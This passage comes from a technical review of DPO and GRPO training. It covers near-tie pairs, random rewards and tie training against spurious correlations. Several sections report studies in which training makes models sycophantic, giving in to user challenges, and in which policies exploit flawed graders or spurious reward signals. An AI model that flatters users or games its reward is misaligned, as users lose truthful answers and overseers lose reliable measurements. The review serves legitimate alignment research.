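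Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this effect likelihood displacement in 2024 and traced it to pairs whose responses have similar internal representations. They showed that training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests more often, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Filtering out the pairs with the most similar representations greatly reduced the problem. These results are strong evidence against the premise that the rest of a model's behavior stays nearly the same when its odds on the compared pairs barely change.

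The forced label causes the displacement in the egg example. If the pair appears twice with opposite winners, the two updates cancel at the reference policy and the weight doesn't change.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the poor reputation of small-margin pairs partly to likelihood displacement. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap in quality score between the two responses, then ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. The pairs with the smallest gaps gave the worst benchmark results, and the policy's margins grew least on them. By that measure the small-gap pairs were conservative, but small policy margins don't rule out displacement, as the egg example shows.

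### Neutral pairs that add up

A pair can have a clear winner overall and still provide no visible evidence about a particular behavior. Training on such pairs can nevertheless change that behavior. Blank, Ying and colleagues tested this in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer, challenged each correct answer with messages such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often the model switched to a wrong one. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 switched 12.5% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 31.6% of the time after DPO.

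The preference data contain almost nothing that resembles this test. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 examples. In those 11, both responses comply with the correction and the better-written one wins. A language model judged every pair and labeled 5.9% of winning responses and 6.4% of losing ones as agreeing with the user's stance. When exactly one response endorsed a false belief, that response won 10.6% of the time. So the data don't reward agreement in general, and they mostly penalize agreement with falsehoods.

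The explanation lies in who wrote the responses. Call Qwen3-32B, the source of the winners in about half of the data, C, and Qwen3-0.6B, the source of the losers, R. Someone who sees two responses in random order and wants to guess which won should use Bayes' rule:

$$P(y_1\text{ won})=\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)+p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)}-\log\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

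This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\log(p_C/p_R)$ as the reward. The reward that best fits the labels measures how much more likely a response is under the large model than under the small one, so it reflects every habit in which the two models differ. For example, on the test questions, Qwen3-32B gave in to 13.6% of challenges and Qwen3-0.6B to 0.6%.

Blank and colleagues trained 15 policies on winners and losers drawn from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variance in the trained policy's rate. Training on only the Qwen pairs produced a rate of 38% with the original labels and 0.6%, far below the starting point, with the labels swapped. Swapping also damaged the model, whose score on the full set of questions fell from 58% to 39%, partly because many of its answers were unreadable. Six other losses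 that contrast a good response with a bad one raised the rate at least as much as DPO did. Supervised training on the winners alone raised it to 21%.

Each pair can contribute very little to the signal. Suppose a habit of phrasing appears in 52% of winners and 48% of losers. Nobody would notice it by reading pairs, but over 125,000 pairs the difference is about 20 standard errors. If the policy fits only that habit, the best margin is 0.16, which multiplies the odds of the habit by about 5 when beta is 0.1. The average feature difference here is small but always in the same direction, whereas it was zero for the balanced set of ties in the earlier calculation with features.

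This also explains why filtering fails. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs that an otherwise effective method had identified as the source of the behavior, and its rate didn't fall. Training on random samples of the Qwen pairs raised the rate to 14% with 10,000 pairs, 27% with 50,000 and 31% with 75,000.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found the same mechanism with style. They prove that when one fixed model writes all the winners and another writes all the losers, a feature that one model uses more often predicts the label with an accuracy of one half plus half the difference in frequency. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier that used only formatting, such as bold type and hash marks, separated winners from losers fairly well for one pair of models and perfectly for another. Policies trained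 on data from a single pair of models ranked their training pairs with accuracy 27 percentage points higher than policies trained on a mixed and judged dataset, but did worse on benchmarks. OLMo2-1B's average benchmark score rose 4.8 points with the mixed data and fell 0.1 with the single-pair data.

Other work suggests that the problem comes from this way of building data rather than from preference data as such. Tülu 3 is an earlier open model whose preference data came from many models, with GPT as the judge. Its sycophancy rate fell slightly during DPO, from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues replaced the responses in that data with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27%. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares how strongly supervised and preference data align with an internal direction for sycophancy, and finds that preference data scores consistently higher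 only for Olmo 3.

Pairs can also transmit a trait when their responses don't come from a fixed pair of authors. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that selects pairs from an ordinary dataset based on how an instruction such as "be sycophantic" would shift a model's probabilities for the two responses. The selected pairs look unrelated to the instruction, but DPO on them produces the behavior, even in a different model.

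The evidence on sycophancy comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one kind of test. Results also depend on the wording of the challenge. When the user named a specific wrong answer, Olmo 3 gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% afterward, so DPO had little room to increase the rate. Still, the result with swapped labels is hard to explain except by the difference between the two source models.

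As evidence about sycophancy, the Qwen pairs are more like missing comparisons than ties. They don't hold the behavior at its starting rate, so it changes with whatever else the data teach. To keep the rate steady, a developer would need balanced pairs in which giving in wins as often as it loses, or source models that give in about equally often, as Blank and colleagues recommend. Drawing responses from many models also helps, but only partly. Training on the GPT-judged half of the Olmo 3 data, which came from 23 models, still raised the rate to 21%.

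### Remedies

Researchers have proposed several ways to handle ambiguous pairs and mostly evaluate these methods by benchmark scores. A higher score doesn't mean that the policy stayed closer to its reference.

Filtering by margin is the simplest approach. Deng and colleagues score each pair with an external reward model and with the implicit reward of a small DPO-trained model, then keep the pairs on which both clearly agree with the label. The two rewards are only weakly correlated, so requiring agreement removes many pairs. In one experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs chosen in different ways. The table shows the win rates, as judged by GPT-4.

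| Training pairs | Summarization | Helpful and harmless dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| External margin near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| External margin most strongly against the label | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Both sources favor the label | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Training on near-ties worked somewhat worse than training on random pairs, and training on pairs whose labels contradicted the reward model worked far worse. Some of the benefit of filtering may therefore come from removing wrong labels rather than ambiguous ones.

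Filtering is likely to move the policy further from its reference. In Deng and colleagues' analysis, selecting pairs with large margins inflates the fitted weights, which offsets the shrinkage from noise. If the model can rank all the selected pairs correctly, larger weights always reduce the loss, so they consider regularization or early stopping essential. The margins in their training runs also grew fastest on the selected pairs.

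Pang and colleagues keep the near-ties but train on them differently. Their method, MixDPO, first runs DPO on the pairs with larger score gaps, then does supervised training on the winners of the remaining pairs, about a tenth of UltraFeedback. For Llama-3-8B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.4% with plain DPO to 14.4%, but the Arena-Hard score fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. When supervised training used half of the pairs instead, the AlpacaEval win rate was only 3.8%, about the same as before preference fine-tuning.

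Supervised training on winners counteracts likelihood displacement because it raises the winner's probability directly. But its loss has no reference policy, and it doesn't treat the pair as a tie. On the egg pair, it would keep raising the probability of B, which won by a very small margin. MixDPO improves some benchmark scores without restoring the model's closeness to the base.

Khorasani and colleagues propose UNM-DPO, which learns a noise scale $q$ for each prompt and models the probability that B beats A as $\sigma((r_B-r_A)/q)$. A larger $q$ counteracts shrinkage because it takes a larger true reward gap to produce the same votes on a noisier prompt. For example, a 73% preference implies a gap of 1 when $q$ is 1 and a gap of 2 when $q$ is 2.

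The main version of the method uses the loss $-\log\sigma((m-\tau k)/q)$, where $k$ is the strength of the preference from 1 to 3 and $\tau$ is a constant, so even a slight preference has a positive target margin, $\tau k$. Khorasani and colleagues keep $q$ between 0.5 and 2 and estimate it from five auxiliary policies, each of which scores only prompts it didn't train on. When the margin equals $\tau k$, the gradient on it has size $1/(2q)$, which is four times smaller on the noisiest prompts than on the least noisy. This slows training on noisy prompts, as a smaller learning rate would, but an infinite margin still minimizes the loss on a single label. The method also drops ties before training.

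The best version of the method, which also corrects for response length, beat plain DPO 65.3% of the time on 800 HelpSteer3 prompts with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With the noise scale fixed at 1, the win rate was 56.6%. Khorasani and colleagues don't claim that $q$ measures disagreement between annotators. They prove that one comparison between two different responses can't identify it, and most of their prompts have only one such comparison.

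PLC-DPO, the method of Cho and colleagues, comes closer to restoring the constraint that a tie provides. It treats each label as possibly correct, reversed or a tie, estimates a weight for each case from the policy's current margin, and mixes three losses accordingly. The tie loss is

$$\log\big(1+e^{|m|}\big)=\log\big(2\cosh(m/2)\big)+\frac{|m|}{2}$$

The first term on the right is the loss for a balanced tie, and the second is a penalty on the absolute margin. At a margin of 1, the two terms together pull the margin toward zero with a strength of 0.73, compared with 0.23 for a balanced tie. At very small margins, the combined pull is still about 0.5, while the pull from a balanced tie nearly vanishes.

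However, the tie loss gets little weight. On pairs judged by several people, the average weight for a tie was 0.08 when the judgments were unanimous and 0.10 when most of them were ties. The method also subtracts the running average margin before it assigns the weights. Once that average is positive, a pair with a margin of zero counts as evidence for a reversed label, and the method starts to push the pair in that direction.

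When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs that had equal scores, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% to 68.5%. So PLC-DPO handles ties better than DPO when the data force a choice between the two responses. But label reversal contributes more to its usual advantage than the tie loss does. In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the tie loss lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing label reversal lowered it to 51.6%.

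Fisch and colleagues change the target instead. They train an ordinary reward model, then train the policy with a squared error so that its margin on each pair matches the difference between the two rewards. If B's reward is 0.08 higher than A's, any margin above 0.08 increases the loss. They prove that, with sufficiently varied data, this has the same solution as maximizing reward with a KL penalty. A more cautious version uses several reward models and optimizes for the least favorable one, which amounts to adding another KL term. Both versions perform about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and better on biased data, especially the cautious one.

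Of these remedies, this one most directly keeps the model close to the base on near-ties, provided that the reward model scores the two responses in those pairs almost equally. A reward model trained on one label per pair can also inflate its margins if it is large enough to memorize the labels. Fisch and colleagues respond that developers can regularize and inspect an explicit reward model more easily than a policy.

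## Reinforcement learning with identical or random rewards

In reinforcement learning, feedback can be uninformative because every response to a prompt gets the same reward, or because the rewards are unrelated to quality. Identical rewards do not change the policy unless there is a KL penalty, which pulls it back toward the reference policy. Random rewards, however, can change the policy substantially.

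### Advantages in a group of eight

GRPO turns the reward $r_i$ of each response in a group into an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative advantages, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Suppose a grader scores answers to the egg question, giving 1 to those that mention cold water and 0 to the rest. If two of eight answers mention it, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Those two each get an advantage of 1.73, and the other six each get −0.58. If all eight mention it, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero.

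| Rewarded responses out of 8 | Advantage with reward | Advantage without reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |
| 0 | – | 0 |

If only one response in a group is rewarded, it gets the largest advantage possible for a group of this size. The rewards have no effect if no response in the group is rewarded.

With equal rewards, only the KL term can still produce a gradient, and its pull toward the reference model is weak at common settings. Suppose training on other prompts has raised the probability of answer B from its reference value of 80% to 90%. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to B's log odds is then 0.073. Multiplying this by 0.001, the KL coefficient Han and colleagues used, gives a pull of 0.00007. A group with seven rewarded B answers and one unrewarded A answer pushes B's log odds up with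 a strength of 0.33, about 4,500 times as much.

Groups with equal rewards become more common as the policy improves. If it succeeds half the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight have equal rewards. At a success rate of 90% the share is 43%, and at 99% it is 92%.

### Problems with no variance in reward

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examines training on problems where every response earns the same reward. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer. The researchers sampled 512 responses per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and selected 190 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, that the model got either always right or always wrong. They then tracked KL divergence, average advantage and accuracy during GRPO training on these problems and on ordinary MATH data. On the 190 problems,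 the advantage signal vanished and the KL term dominated the updates. The researchers conclude that such problems mainly limit how far the policy moves and do little to improve it.

This agrees with the theory, but the test is weak. The policy starts at the reference, where the gradient of the KL term is also zero, so there was almost no drift for the KL term to reverse. Average advantage is also a weak diagnostic because the advantages in any GRPO group sum to zero, although an average over tokens can differ from zero when responses vary in length. A stronger test would mix the 190 problems into an ordinary run, keep the number of passes over the other problems fixed, and check whether KL divergence falls on unrelated prompts.

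Problems that the model almost always fails can be more harmful than those it always fails. The same team trained the model on single problems that it had failed in all eight initial attempts. On one, a geometry problem with the answer 40, the model sometimes gave the number with no reasoning, and the grader rewarded it. Over 58 training steps, the average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and accuracy on MATH-500, a test set of 500 problems, fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. An accidental reward broke the tie between equally scored responses, much as a forced choice breaks a near-tie, and GRPO's normalization gave that reward a large weight.

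### Training without the pull

In many training runs, developers set the KL coefficient to zero, so nothing pulls the policy toward the reference. Kim and colleagues do this, as do Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. A group with equal rewards then adds nothing to the gradient. It leaves the policy where earlier updates put it, which may be far from the base model, and updates from other prompts can still change the answers to this one. Such a group is more like a missing comparison in DPO than a balanced tie.

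DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, drops these groups. As *ExTra* describes it, DAPO discards problems whose success rate falls outside a set range and keeps sampling until a group contains both successes and failures. This dynamic sampling is the counterpart of discarding ties before DPO. Discarded groups can't pull the model toward the reference model, even if developers use a KL penalty.

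Other methods extract a training signal from groups with identical rewards. *ExTra* adds a bonus, after normalization, for correct responses that differ from earlier ones, so a group of eight correct solutions pushes the policy toward the more unusual ones. This bonus alone raised Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 4.0 points over GRPO. EBPO's shrunken baseline provides a signal when every response in a group fails. These methods are meant to avoid wasted computation, but they also remove the restraint that equal rewards would otherwise place on the policy.

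### Random rewards

If a coin flip decides whether each response gets a reward of 1 or 0, good and bad answers have the same expected advantage, which is zero. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of grading errors, gives a formula for the signal that remains when a grader errs at random. If the grader rewards a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, the signal is multiplied by $J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. For a coin flip, both shares are one half, so $J$ is zero, and the theory reviewed in the survey predicts that the policy will drift rather than stay unchanged.

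Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that such training can produce a large gain in accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially solved 49.4% of MATH-500, with several kinds of reward:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A specific incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
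| An answer in the required format | 13.8 |

They also varied the probability of a random reward. At zero, all rewards are equal, and the model didn't change. At 0.001, the model eventually improved about as much as it did at 0.5. With groups of 16, the size Chen, Li and colleagues used when they adopted these settings, fewer than 2% of groups would contain any reward at a probability of 0.001.

The effect mostly did not transfer to other model families. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models generally stayed the same or got worse with uninformative rewards, although OLMo 2 improved with true rewards.

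Qwen's increased use of Python code helps to explain this. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run it. About 61% of those answers were right, compared with 28% of the others. Training with coin-flip rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 percentage points to overall accuracy, roughly half of the total gain. Shao and colleagues also made the model begin each answer with a statement that it would use Python, which added 15 points without any training.

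Strengthening a model's habits helps only if those habits make correct answers more likely. The same opening cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. One OLMo 2 model already wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those answers were correct, compared with 40% of its answers without code.

### Clipping, contamination or model strength

In 2025, Shao and colleagues suspected that GRPO's clipping rule was responsible but left the exact mechanism open. In their February 2026 revision, they give clipping as the explanation. The rule compares each token's current probability with its probability when the policy sampled the response. Rewards can't raise the probability further once it has risen by more than 20%, or lower it further once it has fallen by more than 20%, but they can still move it back. With random rewards, increases and decreases cancel on average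 within this range, and outside it the probability tends to move back.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Reasoning or Memorization?* why clipping favors likely tokens. A token with a probability of 85% can't rise by 20%, because that would take it to 102%. Its upward pushes are therefore never clipped, but its downward pushes can be. For a token at 50%, both can be clipped. Over many updates, likely tokens become likelier. When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three ways, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, though some unclipped runs improved by chance.

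Wu and colleagues accept this bias but argue that it mainly brings out memorized answers. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model completed any problem. They then generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Correct rewards steadily improved performance on these, but random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains that faded on the longer problems.

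Shao and colleagues' results on AIME, a mathematics competition, support the same conclusion. Random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points on the 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, which were written after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

Wu and colleagues add that some of the gain comes from a low starting score. Qwen's base models do worse when the prompt uses the official chat format, and much of the apparent improvement only returns them to the accuracy they had without it.

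Chen, Li and colleagues dispute both explanations. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping was active at most 0.2% of the time. The model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. They calculate that the unclipped update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But with random rewards the unclipped update averages to zero, and a small correction in a constant direction can add up to a larger total effect over hundreds of steps.

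Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If $c$ of $G$ responses are correct, replacing true rewards with coin flips reduces the correct responses' total reward above the group average by an expected $c(G-c)/G$. In a group of 16, this is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. Consistent with this, a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before the unclipped run became unstable. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had no comparable gain.

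However, the formula also gives 1.75 when only 2 of 16 responses are correct. It measures a loss relative to true rewards, so it can explain why strong models lose little but not why they improve. The Llama result doesn't rule out contamination either, since Chen, Li and colleagues say both the model's base and its teacher show signs of it on MATH-500.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separate the effect of the model from that of its responses. They took one checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B from the end of its main pretraining and another from 5 billion tokens later, after training had moved to more selective data. Each checkpoint generated responses to synthetic arithmetic word problems. Both checkpoints then trained on the same responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs per combination. The table shows the average gain in percentage points:

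| Source of the responses | Earlier checkpoint (starts at 2.5%) | Later checkpoint (starts at 13.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from identical data, so response quality can't fully explain the gains. High starting accuracy isn't necessary, since this checkpoint started at 13.5%. Memorized test answers are an unlikely cause because the problems were synthetic.

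The gains were erratic, though. When models trained on their own responses, the average change ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points across twelve checkpoints from the later stage and exceeded 10 points at only three. The 26.8-point average came mostly from four of eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

Mao and colleagues then replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real questions from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Neither version contained a problem to solve, so the instruction probably brought out general habits, such as working in steps, that random updates could strengthen. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have learned to produce its answers more reliably.

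No single explanation fits all of these results. Random rewards seem to shift a policy at random among behaviors it can already produce. Clipping can bias these shifts toward the more likely behaviors, and the result can look like learning if the model has memorized answers or has a skill it rarely uses. The large differences between runs fit this account better than they fit a consistent training signal from the algorithm itself.

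### Closeness and amplification

A policy can strengthen the base model's habits and still move away from the base model, because staying close means keeping the reference odds between behaviors. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, Qwen's odds of writing code rose from about 1.9 to 1 to about 22 to 1. Its answers still looked typical of the base model, but the alternatives had nearly disappeared. In DPO, balanced ties between answers with and without code would have resisted this change.

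A large change in one visible behavior can produce only a small KL divergence. If only the share of answers with code had changed, the KL divergence would have been 0.28, whereas the translation policies trained with DPO often reached 10 to 50.

Wu and colleagues compared Qwen's answers before and after training using ROUGE-L, a measure of textual overlap that runs from 0 to 1. On MATH-500, the overlap was 0.60 with random rewards and 0.56 with correct ones. On ten-step arithmetic, it was 0.25 with random rewards and 0.19 with correct ones. Random rewards changed the text somewhat less than correct rewards did, but the arithmetic answers still differed considerably from the originals. It is hard to say how much of the difference came from training without knowing how much two samples from the untrained model would overlap.

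Random rewards don't always reinforce the policy's most likely output, either. In the runs by Chen, Li and colleagues, the policy's outputs became less varied with clipping and more varied without it, and accuracy could improve in both cases. For a choice between two options, they calculate that unclipped random rewards tend to narrow the gap in probability when the likelier option is above 82%, and to widen it otherwise. The calculation doesn't include the reference policy, so there is no reason to expect the drift to end near that policy.

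Clipping limits how far the model moves from the policy that produced the latest responses. Because that policy changes throughout training, many small steps can still take the model far from its base, so clipping can't replace a KL penalty here.

### From verifiable rewards to preference rewards

The formula for advantages applies to any reward, but exact ties are rare when a reward model outputs a continuous score. Suppose it gives four egg answers a reward of 0.701 and four a reward of 0.702. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into advantages of −1 and 1, the same as for rewards of 0 and 1. GRPO therefore treats this near-tie much like a forced choice. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Gupta and Joshi describe, leaves out the division, so the advantages would be only −0.0005 and 0.0005. A judge that scores answers from 1 to 5 would produce more exact ties, and the earlier results on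 equal rewards apply to those.

Noise in preference data also usually differs from a coin flip for every response. Shao and colleagues drew new random rewards throughout training, so no behavior earned them consistently. A reward model trained on careless clicks gives the same response the same score every time. If the clicks happened to favor a warm tone, the policy can learn to use that tone to earn more reward.

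Gupta and Joshi find that reward errors a policy can learn to exploit do far more damage than random ones. In one study they review, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final score on MATH-500 only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, on simple arithmetic tasks, a grader that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Their survey mostly leaves out reward models trained on human preferences, so applying this result to such models is an inference. The result fits the sycophancy experiments, in which small but consistent differences between winners and losers changed the policy.

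Balanced ties in DPO push a drifting margin back toward zero, but random rewards in GRPO without a KL term don't pull the policy back toward the reference. The Qwen results are therefore poor evidence that tied pairs would make a DPO policy drift from its reference. They do suggest that developers who run GRPO on noisy preference scores can't rely on the noise to keep a model near its base, and a KL coefficient of 0.001 may be too small to keep it there.

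## Good behaviors of the base model that this conservatism preserves

A reference policy already has most of its abilities when preference fine-tuning begins. It can recall facts, write code, follow instructions and answer the same question in several ways. Preference data cover little of this. A hundred votes on the egg answers don't show whether the model can still translate Portuguese, yet training on them changes parameters that translation also uses. The argument for staying close to the reference policy is therefore the same as the argument for shrinkage. If the evidence for a change is weak, the expected benefit is small, and the change may damage something that nobody is measuring.

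Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, is one example. Suppose a model is asked for the year of an obscure battle and gives one date 70% of the time and another 30%. On such questions, its more frequent answer is right 70% of the time. If judges who don't know the answer split evenly, the odds formula leaves the first date's probability at 70%. If 55% of them favor the first date because it looks more familiar, its probability rises to 95% with beta at 0.1, although such answers are still right only 70% of the time.

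OpenAI reported in *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made its calibration worse. That comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't show how much of the decline came from weak preferences.

### Mean bias and correlation leakage

More direct evidence comes from *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya et al., ICML 2026), which divides the features of a response into causal ones, which determine how good it is, and spurious ones, which correlate with winning in the training data but don't make a response better. In the earlier example, tips are causal and a warm tone is spurious. The good behavior to preserve is whatever indifference to tone the base model had.

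Setting their approximate gradient to zero gives $\Sigma(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})=2\mu/\beta$. With one feature of each kind, the margin that a warm tone earns is

$$m_s=\frac{2(\mu_s-\rho\,\mu_c)}{1-\rho^2}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the share of pairs that the response with the tip wins minus the share it loses, and $\mu_s$ is the same for the warm response. The correlation $\rho$ is 1 if the tip and the warm tone always appear in the same response and 0 if they are unrelated.

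Mean bias is the effect of $\mu_s$. It gave the warm tone its margin of 0.4 in the earlier example, where $\rho$ was zero. Correlation leakage is the effect of $\rho\mu_c$. Suppose warm responses win exactly half the time, responses with the tip win 65% of the time, and the two features are in the same response in three quarters of the pairs. The margin for warmth is then −0.4, so the policy learns to avoid a warm tone.

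Moya and colleagues prove that if either $\mu_s$ or $\rho$ is nonzero, the optimum "generically" puts weight on the spurious feature. The exception is when the two effects cancel, which can happen under ordinary assumptions. If judges follow the Bradley-Terry model and care only about tips, warm responses in the last example win 57.5% of the time simply because they usually contain the tip. Then $\mu_s=\rho\mu_c$ and the margin for warmth is zero. So a correlation between tone and tips is not enough for the optimum to put weight on warmth. Warmth must also predict the winner better or worse than its correlation with tips would imply, perhaps because judges like it or because it tracks some real quality that the model can't easily read from the text. Both seem likely in real data.

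More data of the same kind doesn't remove the reliance, because $\mu$ and $\rho$ are averages over the distribution that produced the pairs. A larger sample only estimates the same wrong margin more precisely. Moya and colleagues bound the policy's shortfall after deployment by the sum of an estimation term, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs, and a shift term, which doesn't depend on that number. The reliance does harm only when warm responses are less likely to be good after deployment than they were in training.

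They checked this with a small neural network whose inputs mixed the two kinds of feature. When they reversed the correlation in the test data, its accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. Replacing a quarter of the pairs with ties raised accuracy to about 70%, but only once the training set was large. With few pairs, estimation error hid most of the benefit.

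### What ties shrink and what they spare

Balanced ties add the quadratic penalty derived earlier, and only on features in which the tied responses differ. Let $\alpha$ be the share of clear pairs in the data. Let $\lambda_0$ be the variance of the spurious differences in clear pairs and $\sigma^2$ their variance in ties. If these variances are the same for every spurious feature, the spurious weights shrink to at most

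$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0+(1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

of their former size. With 30% ties that vary as much as the clear pairs do, this is 70%. If the ties vary five times as much, it is 32%. A few ties between very different responses can therefore do more than many ties between similar ones.

These weights are departures from the reference policy, so ties protect only the good behaviors the reference policy already has. Ties leave its existing spurious weights unchanged.

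Ties move the causal weights toward the values that training on causal features alone would give. In the earlier calculation with correlated features, adding ties raised the margin for tips from 0.40 to 0.51, and training on tips alone would have given 0.60. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, ties closed about 80% of the corresponding gap. Ties between responses of slightly different quality also worked, but they added a small penalty on the causal weights, which grows with the difference in quality.

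### The hotel experiment

In their language model test, the team trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO to recommend the better of two hotels. A hotel's true value depended on its price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven other attributes, including the street number, the age of the building and the size of the lobby, had no effect on its value but correlated with it at 0.99 in the 5,000 training pairs.

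To make an informative tie, the team took two hotels of nearly equal value, gave one the best spurious attributes and the other the worst, and chose the winner at random. In non-informative ties, the spurious attributes followed the small difference in value. Ties made up 30% of the training data. The table shows how often the model recommended the better hotel.

| Training data | Same correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
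|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With non-informative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Reversing the spurious correlation lowered accuracy by 28 points without informative ties and by 6 points with them. The ties did not lower accuracy on the original distribution. The model trained with ties did worse when the correlation was absent than when it was reversed, which looks odd because a model that still relied slightly on the spurious attributes should show the opposite pattern.

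The runs with ties also had more training data, which could explain some of the improvement. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* points out that both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, but only the informative ones reached 87%. This is good evidence that the amount of data didn't cause the ten-point difference between them. For the rest of the improvement, the post relies on the neural network result, where adding more clear pairs didn't help.

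In a separate sweep with five random seeds, accuracy under reversal rose from 64.1% without ties to 86.4% when ties were half of the data. The first 10% of ties accounted for half of that gain, so a developer wouldn't need many. The experiment used a one-billion-parameter model and an artificial task, and it measured accuracy rather than distance from the reference policy.

### Ties on which the model is already indifferent

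In *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya and colleagues choose which ties to use by estimating how adding each one would change a trained policy's reliance on spurious features. To first order, the effect is proportional to the product of two terms. The first is the strength of the tie's push on the policy, which is zero if the policy is already indifferent. The second is how well that push opposes the reliance, and if it has the wrong sign, the tie increases the reliance.

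Calculating that term takes a lot of computation. If a developer knows only the margins, and the ties vary in the same way as the training pairs, the expected benefit of a tie with margin $m$ is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$. A tie with a margin of 2 then has about 300 times the expected benefit of one with a margin of 0.1.

On a version of the hotel task with reversed correlations, accuracy was 92.1% with the 500 ties that had the largest margins and 74.6% with 500 random ties. In a second task, the safer of two responses always won and usually contained more emojis. When the unsafe response had more emojis, accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. The advantage of selecting ties by margin disappeared as the selection grew to include the whole pool.

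This narrows the claim that ambiguous feedback makes a model conservative. A dataset can contain thousands of ties that have no effect, because the clear pairs never moved the policy on the features that distinguish the tied responses. These ties would have an effect only if later training moved their margins.

### Finding true ties

Someone has to establish that two responses are equally good, and Moya and colleagues leave open the problem of constructing ties automatically. In the hotel task, they knew each hotel's value because they wrote the formula for it.

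One reader of the forum post said that weakening a correlation by changing the dataset seemed like cheating, and asked how the method would help when a response looks good to a fallible judge but isn't. The reply was that tie training is meant for models that learn the wrong goal from correct labels, that it doesn't fix wrong labels, and that pairs of equally good responses will be hard to collect in some domains. Its advantage is that developers don't need to know which features are spurious, as long as the tied responses differ in them.

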